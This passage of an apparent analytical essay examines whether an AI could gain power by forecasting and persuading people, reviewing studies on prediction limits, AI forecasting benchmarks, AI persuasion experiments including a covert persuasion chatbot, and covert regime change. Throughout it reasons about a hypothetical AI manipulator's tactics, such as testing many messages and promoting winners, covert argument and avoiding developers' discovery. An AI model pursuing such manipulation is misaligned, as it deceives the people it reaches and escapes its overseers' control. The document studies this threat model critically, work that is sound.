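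Average retweet counts were much easier to predict than counts for individual tweets. An earlier model that Martin and colleagues discuss had an R² of only about 0.34 for individual tweets, but its predicted and actual retweet counts agreed almost perfectly on average, with an R² of about 0.98.

Martin and colleagues then tested how well a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do. They simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, in which each user passed a post to each neighbour with a fixed probability. The forecaster knew who had started each cascade and exactly how infectious the post was. When all posts were equally infectious, at a level that matched real tweets, the highest possible R² was about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, it fell to 0.60. Imperfect knowledge also lowered R². With all posts again equally infectious,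 R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

Variety among posts makes their reach harder to predict because the most infectious posts are also the least predictable. In the simplest model of this kind, each person passes a post to a random number of others that follows a Poisson distribution with average R. The post reaches 1/(1 − R) people on average, including its author, with a variance of R/(1 − R)³. If R is 0.2, it reaches 1.25 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If R is 0.8, it reaches 5 people on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A manipulator who wants a long chain of reactions has to use a highly infectious post, and nobody can predict its reach closely, even knowing exactly how infectious it is.

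These simulations concern ex-ante prediction, which uses only what was known before the process began. Forecasters do much better if they can "peek" at the first few reactions before predicting the rest. Martin and colleagues explain that forecasters who peek are predicting that a post will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today, whereas ex-ante forecasters are predicting that it will succeed because of certain properties it has.

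Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, tested how well early interest in an item predicts its later popularity on four websites. They used data on the first five people to like a song, photo, book or link to predict whether, after 28 days (10 for Twitter), it would be more popular than the median item that had also reached five people. Guessing would be right half the time. Their models were right for 73% of books on Goodreads, 75% of photos on Flickr, 81% of songs on Last.fm and 83% of links on Twitter. Nearly all of this accuracy came from how quickly the item reached the fifth person. A model trained on this speed at one site worked almost as well on the others.

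Forecasts improve further when forecasters watch a discussion for longer. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, predicted how many people would join discussions on the social networks Reddit and Bluesky. On Reddit's futurology forum, a forecast from the opening post alone was typically wrong by a factor of about 4. After three hours, when only 16% of the eventual comments had appeared, it was wrong by a factor of less than 2. Some of this gain is automatic, because the early participants count towards the final total. Sahu and colleagues also found that errors generally grew as they extended the forecast from 4 hours ahead to 24.

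Peeking supports the reply from feedback because it shows how much a few early observations can improve prediction. A manipulator who has to choose one message in advance faces the limits Martin and colleagues describe, but could make the problem much easier by releasing a hundred messages, waiting for the fifth reaction to each and promoting only those that reached it fastest. This is closer to the problem Shulman and colleagues studied. Martin and colleagues themselves say that marketers could use early results to adjust a running campaign.

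But someone can know which posts are succeeding without knowing how to make one succeed. When Shulman and colleagues compared items that had reached five people in about the same time, accuracy fell below 65%. Of the 25 features they studied, 12, such as how closely the early users were connected, predicted higher popularity on one site and lower popularity on another. In control theory, a controller needs to know both a system's present state and how it will respond to a push. Peeking gives a good measurement of the present state but reveals little about the response.

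### Experts against the rule that nothing will change

Experts have a poor record of forecasting world events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had spent about two decades giving probabilities for political and economic outcomes. A typical question asked whether some quantity would rise, fall or stay about the same. The average expert did hardly better than chance. The best human forecasters accounted for only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while crude rules that extended past trends accounted for 25% to 30%, and more careful statistical models for 47%. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

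In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy also declined the further ahead they forecast, nearing chance at about five years. The superforecasters' later success at 300 days is well within that limit.

But the limit differs between subjects. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose two things that rarely change, national borders and the list of countries with nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders. One possible reason is that a nuclear programme takes many years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, while a state can break up within months.

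Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) tested how well social scientists could predict slower changes in public opinion and mood. In two tournaments, teams received past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and made monthly predictions of each for the following year. The first tournament drew 86 teams. The second, six months later, drew 120 and let earlier teams revise their forecasts. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as the historical average, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they used simpler models, relied on past data and had expertise in the subject.

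The most recent large test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but members of neither group individually beat a rule predicting no change or a rule predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

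The largest errors included both underestimates and overestimates of progress. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. People's accuracy on these questions was unrelated to their views about disasters later in the century, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

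The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Those rules would be of little use to a manipulator, who needs to predict the effects of changing something. The tournaments scored forecasts of what would happen, not of what a deliberate action would cause, so their results may make a manipulator's task look easier or harder than it is.

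### Chance or missing information

Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that no prediction score can show that most of what happens to people is chance. Some errors come from real randomness and others from uncollected information or a poor model, but a study measures only the total. The error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible is irreducible only for the variables in their survey.

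The two children with identical records may have received different grades, 2 and 4, by pure luck. Or one of them may have a sick father, and adding that fact to the records would remove the error. The prediction scores would be the same in either case. Even the death of Bella's father might not have been a complete surprise to someone with his medical records, since the Danish model can predict some early deaths.

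In the Dutch study, the best models based on government registers used very different methods but reached similar F1 scores of about 0.6, and training them on more than about 100,000 people hardly helped. A survey of fewer than 1,400 people contained information that the registers lacked and supported better predictions, so 0.6 was not the natural limit, as someone with only the registers might have concluded. Unusual sources can also be informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* describes predictions from essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958.

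Yan and Rahal's objection is convincing, but it also undermines any claim that a superintelligent system would remove most of the error, since nobody can tell how much of the error is chance. Xu and colleagues recommend estimating the upper limit of accuracy before working on better methods, because there is little point in improving a forecast that is already near the limit. For most social outcomes, any such estimate depends on assumptions about what is random. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does. Better knowledge of biology might make some of the chance in conception predictable, but only with data on individual cycles and cells that will probably never be available. They also left out chance in meeting a partner or losing a job, and including it would lower the limit.

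Low scores are still evidence about what intelligence can do with a fixed set of data. When 160 teams using different methods make nearly the same predictions, a cleverer method would probably not add much unless it drew on knowledge from outside the data. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that extra skill adds little at long range. It is much weaker evidence about a system that can collect new data, for example by asking people questions or reading their messages. It is almost no evidence about a system that can wait and see, because such a system can respond to events without forecasting them, as Bella's teachers could when her father died.

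### Outcomes that stay predictable for years

A few outcomes in Cantrell and colleagues' study were far more predictable than the rest, although the forecasts looked six years ahead.

| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Whether the carer, if a biological parent, was married to the other parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Child's skin colour | 0.58 |
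| Child's weight | 0.56 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

Facts about parents were generally easier to predict than facts about their children (median R² of 0.11 versus 0.02). Scales that combined several answers, such as a measure of hardship covering hunger, eviction and unpaid bills, were also easier to predict than other outcomes, probably because chance effects on single answers partly cancel out.

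Predicting these outcomes doesn't take much intelligence. For height, the best of thousands of models scored 0.62, and so did a formula using only the child's sex and their height for their age at 9. Lundberg and colleagues had suggested that outcomes like height would be exceptions to the general rule of low predictability, because their past values are such a good guide. They also expected an exception for very short horizons, such as a single day. Yan and Rahal similarly note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than in the third election from now.

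A simple model shows how persistence and horizon are related. Suppose that a quantity keeps a fraction ρ of its departure from the average each year, and that random events supply the rest of its variation. The best forecast t years ahead then has

R² = ρ^(2t)

If ρ is 0.95, R² is 0.90 after one year and 0.54 after six, which is close to the figure for household income. After 25 years it is 0.08. If ρ is 0.5, R² is 0.25 after one year and almost zero after six. So long-range forecasts can fail without chaos, because new accidents gradually replace the effects of the old situation.

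The same fraction determines how long a change lasts. If someone raises the quantity by one unit, ρ^t of the increase remains after t years. When ρ is 0.95, about 74% is left after six years, compared with less than 2% when ρ is 0.5. A manipulator would therefore gain most by changing something persistent, such as who is married to whom, who holds a post or what a law requires. But a message alone seldom changes these things, and changes to them are the ones other people are most likely to notice.

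## Whether AI forecasters can go beyond the best humans

The models that predicted children's grades or the spread of tweets each learned from one kind of record. Researchers have also tested general-purpose language models on the questions superforecasters answer, such as who will win an election or whether one country will attack another. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at such forecasts, arguing that humans are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. By late 2026 the best AI systems had matched the best humans on questions about the next few months, but nobody had shown that the AI systems were clearly better.

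### Level with the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated records such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, taken from websites where people bet on events or estimate their probabilities. Dataset questions suit a machine because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of past data and working out how often something happens. Market questions more often concern a single event with no close precedent.

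In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. (The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better.) A linear projection put parity at about November 2026, but it came sooner, at least for systems built specifically for forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

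The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. On market questions alone, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

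Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the institute has to compare their results with an AI's answers to later questions. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on the later questions it answered. The comparison is fair only if the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If prices had become more accurate, the method would understate AI's progress.

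Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a different objection, that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers. They normally discuss questions and update their forecasts as news arrives, and trials have shown that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

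Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has more recent human results. In most seasons since 2024, it has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions nobody yet knew the answers to, hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A one-point difference in score means roughly that one team gave the actual outcome a probability 1% higher than the other did, such as 50.5% instead of 50%.

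| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart 93.5% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best systems have caught up. Professionals may also use language models in their own work. If they do, the contest is between AI alone and humans helped by AI, and a draw would not show that the humans could have done as well unaided.

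Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup, in which humans and bots compete on about fifty questions. Humans finished first and second in spring 2026, and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points, 40 more than the human in second place, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares these contests to exhibition matches, though de Neufville works with Preseen and thinks AI is now close to the best humans. Luck plays a large part over fifty questions, and only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also there partway through the summer. The autumn Cup opened on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

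### What the market price contributes

For each market question, ForecastBench gives every entrant the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant can therefore do well by copying that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying is worth, using 423,396 forecasts on questions that had since resolved. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index:

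index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50, while perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
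| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models did hardly better than a coin toss without the price. They did far better when given it, but repeating it unchanged would have been more accurate still. These models have no access to current news, so their results reflect what a plain language model has learned about world events rather than what a purpose-built system can retrieve.

Dominus then tested 527 entrants against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Each beats the market when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

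Dominus is slightly unfair to say that the 442 lost to the price they were shown, because this test measures their scores against the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. About a quarter of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard beat the older price, although some of them will have been lucky. A good forecaster working independently would often agree with a good market, so close agreement with the market doesn't prove copying.

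Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI, the market and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market, and according to its explanations, it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. The superforecasters did better than both. Before one meeting, they gave a 100% chance of a cut while market prices implied a little over 90%, and the cut came. That is a single meeting, and a forecaster who is always that confident will eventually be badly wrong.

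A manipulator can't look up a prediction-market price for whether a particular official will sign a form. ForecastBench therefore greatly overstates how well the simpler models would do at a manipulator's task. The effect is harder to judge for the best systems, because nobody has published their scores with and without the market price. The Metaculus contests are better evidence of independent skill, although a bot can still search the web for related prices.

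AI forecasters rely heavily on search. Metaculus's review *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a live trial in which removing a system's access to search multiplied its Brier score, a measure of error, by 3.6. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is how much it can read. He says it does research in half an hour that would take him a week, and Preseen's system once worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He used to think forecasting depended mostly on judgement, but now suspects that people use judgement because they don't have time for the analysis. This advantage lies in observing the present, like the one a reader of Barak and Edelman imagined for an AI running Amazon. It would shrink where the relevant facts are private, unless the AI could ask people for them.

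### How much room is left

If AI has only just reached the human level at forecasting, it may stop there or go far beyond it. Scott Alexander's blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives an argument for each outcome.

The case that AI forecasters won't go far beyond the best humans comes from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of predictions about sports results and films' box-office takings. Prediction markets, which combine the knowledge of many people with money at stake, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for films. The sports model used only which team was at home and each team's win-loss record. If so much extra effort gains so little, the simple models may already be close to the best possible forecast, with the remaining error irreducible.

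Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. He argues that 3% looks small only because of what it is a percentage of. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced its error by 0.8 percentage points, and switching to the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much. The simple model for films also used fairly informative data, including the number of screens showing each film and how often people had searched for it online.

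Alexander also objects that sport is a poor guide to politics, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The 2010 study had already addressed this with a separate comparison limited to games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's typical error in those games was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, still a gap of under 4%. Alexander isn't persuaded, and points out that Metaculus's professionals improve on a 50% guess by 0.13 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. But this shows only that the average question about politics is easier than the average question about sport. Almost anyone could predict that the United States won't bomb Canada next month, and such questions add to the 0.13 without showing whether a better forecaster could improve on it.

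To estimate the ceiling on AI forecasting, Alexander uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Samotsvety, which he treats as the best human team, scores 40 to 50. He then asks how far an ideal AI would surpass the best humans if its lead were like one seen elsewhere, such as in chess. Chess programs can now give up 2.4 pawns at the start and still hold their own against top humans. He rounds this to three pawns, about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

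| Assumed lead of an ideal AI over the best humans | Score | Average probability it gives to events that happen when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The same as prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The same as Samotsvety's lead over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Three times Samotsvety's lead, by analogy with chess | 85 | 62% |

Moving a market from 50% to 54% is a larger improvement than it sounds, because the figure is an average that includes the times the AI moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI is calibrated, and when the market says 50%, it says 64% half the time and 36% the other half. Of every hundred events that happen, it will have given 64 of them a 64% chance and the other 36 a 36% chance. Its average for those events is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or 54%. So even the lowest estimate implies that the AI typically disagrees with the market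 by 14 points and is right to do so. At even odds, it would gain an average of 28 cents for every dollar it bet. The highest estimate corresponds to a disagreement of about 24 points.

An advantage like that would make a trader very rich over thousands of bets, but it does much less for a long fixed plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with two possible approaches, only one of which will work, and the best humans can't tell which. A human planner would get all ten right 0.1% of the time. An AI with a 64% chance of choosing correctly at each step would succeed 1.2% of the time, and one with a 74% chance would succeed 5% of the time. Even Alexander's most generous ceiling would not make the story of the single remark plausible.

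The estimates also depend on some weak figures. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from its own website, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement, and a reader of his draft thought 40 was more realistic. A score of 40 would cut its lead over other professionals from 15 points to 5, lowering the second ceiling from 65 to 45 and the third to about 55. Alexander roughly guessed several of the other conversions, partly with AI help.

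More fundamentally, each comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Chess programs had a lot of room to improve on the best humans, but everything that matters in a chess position is on the board, while much of what decides an election is hidden or hasn't happened yet. Alexander says he is only trying to show what ordinary progress would look like if AI resembled earlier improvements, not to prove the point. The estimates are useful for that purpose, and they suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about the limit on forecasting skill even if no one becomes able to foresee long chains of events.

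### Forecasting what an action would cause

Like the human tournaments, these tests score forecasts of what will happen, but a manipulator needs to know what an action would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) separates two kinds of forecast that people often confuse. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another occurs, while a causal forecast estimates what would change if someone deliberately made the other event occur.

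For example, suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. The economy stays the same whoever wins.

- If the opposition wins, the chance of a weak economy the following year is 0.4/0.6, or 67%.
- If the opposition loses, the chance is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

Both conditional forecasts are exactly right, but electing the opposition has no effect on the economy, so it would be a mistake to treat the 42-point difference as the effect of the election result. A manipulator could make the same mistake about people. If lobbyists mostly call officials who already agree with them, a call is a good sign that an official will vote yes, even if no call has ever changed a vote.

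When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about late 2025, they were significantly less accurate on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the conditional questions meant. Researchers there told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an ordinary intelligent person. They expected a new benchmark to give a better measure within months.

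Forecasters can turn conditional forecasts into causal ones by comparing cases that are alike in everything else that matters. In the election example, a forecaster who considers only weak economies finds that the economy stays weak whoever wins, and the false effect disappears. Holding ten yes-or-no facts constant produces 1,024 combinations. No human team would work through them all, but an AI could do so easily. At least one company already tries something similar, although no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if the list omits an important fact, such as a private grudge that decides how an official votes.

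Nobody can check a causal forecast directly in the real world, because we see only what followed the action somebody took. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times to see the range of outcomes with and without the change. They can then score an AI's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts of the same games.

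*Freeciv* is much simpler than a society, and its rules don't change. Alexander hopes only that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal forecasts will be similar in both. That is uncertain, because an AI could learn what causes what in *Freeciv* by reading the rules, and a ministry has no complete set of rules. A poor result would therefore be more informative than a good one, because an AI that can't predict the effects of its own moves in a game with known rules is unlikely to predict the effects of its actions in a government.

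A system in contact with thousands of people could instead learn by experiment, varying its messages at random. But that works only for effects that appear soon and for situations that recur, so it would help the system predict the first reaction to a message far more than the tenth.

### Months and years

The evidence of parity comes from short-range questions. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 season ran from January to mid-April and that every question had resolved by the end of May. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before 15 March. Cassi's leading entry on ForecastBench dates from May 2026, so its July ranking could reflect only questions that resolved within about ten weeks.

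Nobody can yet know how well these systems forecast several years ahead. A five-year record for a system built in 2026 would not be complete until 2031, and by then its developers would have replaced it. Testing a new model on old questions is faster but unreliable, because the model may have learned the answers in training or may find them in a search. Telling the model to pretend that it doesn't know the answers doesn't solve this. The Metaculus review cites a study in which models told to pretend had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that didn't know. The review gives the same reason for distrusting several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

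Human experts' accuracy approached chance at about five years. AI that equals them at ten weeks might decline in the same way or more slowly. Alexander suggests that greater intelligence may be unusually helpful for some distant questions. He argues that someone who thoroughly understood both AI and economics could say with near certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But the answer also depends on future laws and discoveries.

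Human and AI forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly, even over short periods. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. A single miss like this could be chance, but according to Alexander both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts deny that AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. If it is, the likely reason is that good forecasters rely heavily on how often things have happened before, which misleads them when change is accelerating. A successful attempt by an AI to gain power would also have no precedent.

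For an adaptive strategy, the cost and speed of forecasts may matter more than their accuracy. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer, so even a large organisation can consult one on only a few decisions. An AI of equal skill could make a new forecast before every message. The people it was trying to influence could buy the same forecasts, but they would first have to know which questions to ask.

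## Influence by message over many steps: persuasion, covert campaigns and long AI tasks

Making a new forecast before every message helps little unless the messages change what people do, and keep doing so until the plan is complete. Researchers have measured the immediate effect of a single conversation well, but they know much less about how much of that effect remains months later, or whether the listener then influences anyone else. The best evidence on longer sequences comes from follow-up surveys, secret Cold War attempts to overthrow governments, and AI agents that have run small businesses.

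### Better than debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

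| Human persuaders | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

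The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A developer could remove a present system's lead over the best humans by letting it send only short, slow messages, but the system would still be as persuasive as they are.

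In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the later follow-up found about 15%. Most of the effect apparently fades quickly and a small part lasts, though the two experiments used different models and questions.

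A manipulator can therefore use almost the whole effect to win a person's vote this afternoon, but would have to keep renewing it to have that person's support next year.

Fading matters less if the listener does something that can't easily be undone. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving, but the charity had kept the earlier gifts. A plan made of such completed acts could still work after its helpers lost enthusiasm. But the sums were tiny, and giving to a well-known charity arouses little suspicion.

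People can also trust an AI without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or getting no advice. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, yet all three groups made similar donations. This is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' result, because they had told their AI to pursue donations using a strategy that earlier research had found effective.

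### Whether anyone listens

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an AI that had to wait for the topic to come up. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever that policy came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

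Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. At that rate, covert argument would take more than three years to move opinion by 21 points, even if its effect never faded.

The covert chatbot may have had little effect because it was covert or because the topic seldom came up. Either way, a manipulator has to choose between arguing openly, which people may notice, and waiting for opportunities that may be rare. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. A one-point shift could still decide a very close referendum, but an effect that small would be unlikely to win over a particular official.

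Strangers are even harder to reach. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that pay people to take part mostly measure acceptance. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2026 American midterm campaign in which a chatbot texted voters and only 1.7% replied.

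At that response rate, a campaign that texted a million voters would start 17,000 conversations. If each conversation had the full experimental effect of 12.9 points, and each point meant one more supporter per hundred conversations, the campaign would gain about 2,200 supporters, or 0.2% of the voters it texted. If the effect faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 320 of those supporters would remain ten months later.

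Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because many things decide an election and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. An advertisement also can't respond to the viewer, and in the 2025 experiment, a conversation with the model GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

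The difficulty of getting attention protects strangers much more than it protects people who work with a system every day. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Alice has asked the AI for help and reads everything it writes. The AI can reach her colleagues, who haven't asked it for help, only through her.

### The second listener

Few experiments test whether a persuaded person passes the message on. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially change belief in either direction, and people trusted it more when it had argued for the theory.

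When participants then wrote mock social media posts, those whom the AI had argued out of the theory wrote much more accurate ones. Arguing for the theory had little effect on what people wrote. So the AI could strengthen one person's belief in a false claim without much changing what others would read. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs. A manipulator might do better with a claim that is true and useful, because people have good reasons to repeat it.

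Even a very persuasive system does badly when every listener in a chain has to agree. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 34% for the most successful group of humans. Suppose a plan needs five opponents to change their minds one after another, and each does so independently at those rates. The AI would succeed 2.5% of the time and the human 0.5%, so the AI would nearly always fail despite being more than five times as likely to succeed. If the plan needed only one of the five to change their mind, the AI would succeed 96% of the time.

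### Overthrowing governments in secret

States have attempted long campaigns of secret influence using far more than messages. In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The covert methods included assassinating leaders, sponsoring coups and aiding dissidents.

According to SoBrief's summary of *Covert Regime Change*, the covert operations replaced their targets 39% of the time (about 25 of 64) and the overt ones 66% (about 4 of 6). The overt figure is very uncertain because there were so few cases. The easy covert successes tended to come against weak states with little international influence, such as Guatemala and the Dominican Republic, where the United States had the least to gain.

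According to O'Rourke's research, as reported in War on the Rocks (2019), most of the operations did not stay secret, and many provoked reactions the planners had not expected. In the best-known case, the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953, which strengthened the Shah. The 1979 revolution, many of whose supporters remembered the coup, replaced the Shah with a government hostile to both countries. Nobody can show that the coup caused the revolution, but the planners did not get the lasting ally they had wanted. Replacing a government does not give the intervener control over what the new government does or how long it lasts.

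At a success rate of 39%, the chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 92%. The United States could keep trying after a failure because no victim was strong enough to stop it, but an AI might not get a second attempt if its developers discovered the first.

The comparison with AI is rough in other ways too. The United States had money, weapons and diplomats, which an AI communicating by text wouldn't automatically have. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a thesis on these operations, attributes much of their failure to how the American agencies organised their joint planning. Copies of one AI might coordinate better than those rival agencies did. The thesis also reviews older explanations, including poor intelligence and the difficulty of working through local allies. An AI would depend on local allies even more than the United States did, because it would need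 people for every physical act.

### What goes wrong when AI agents work for months

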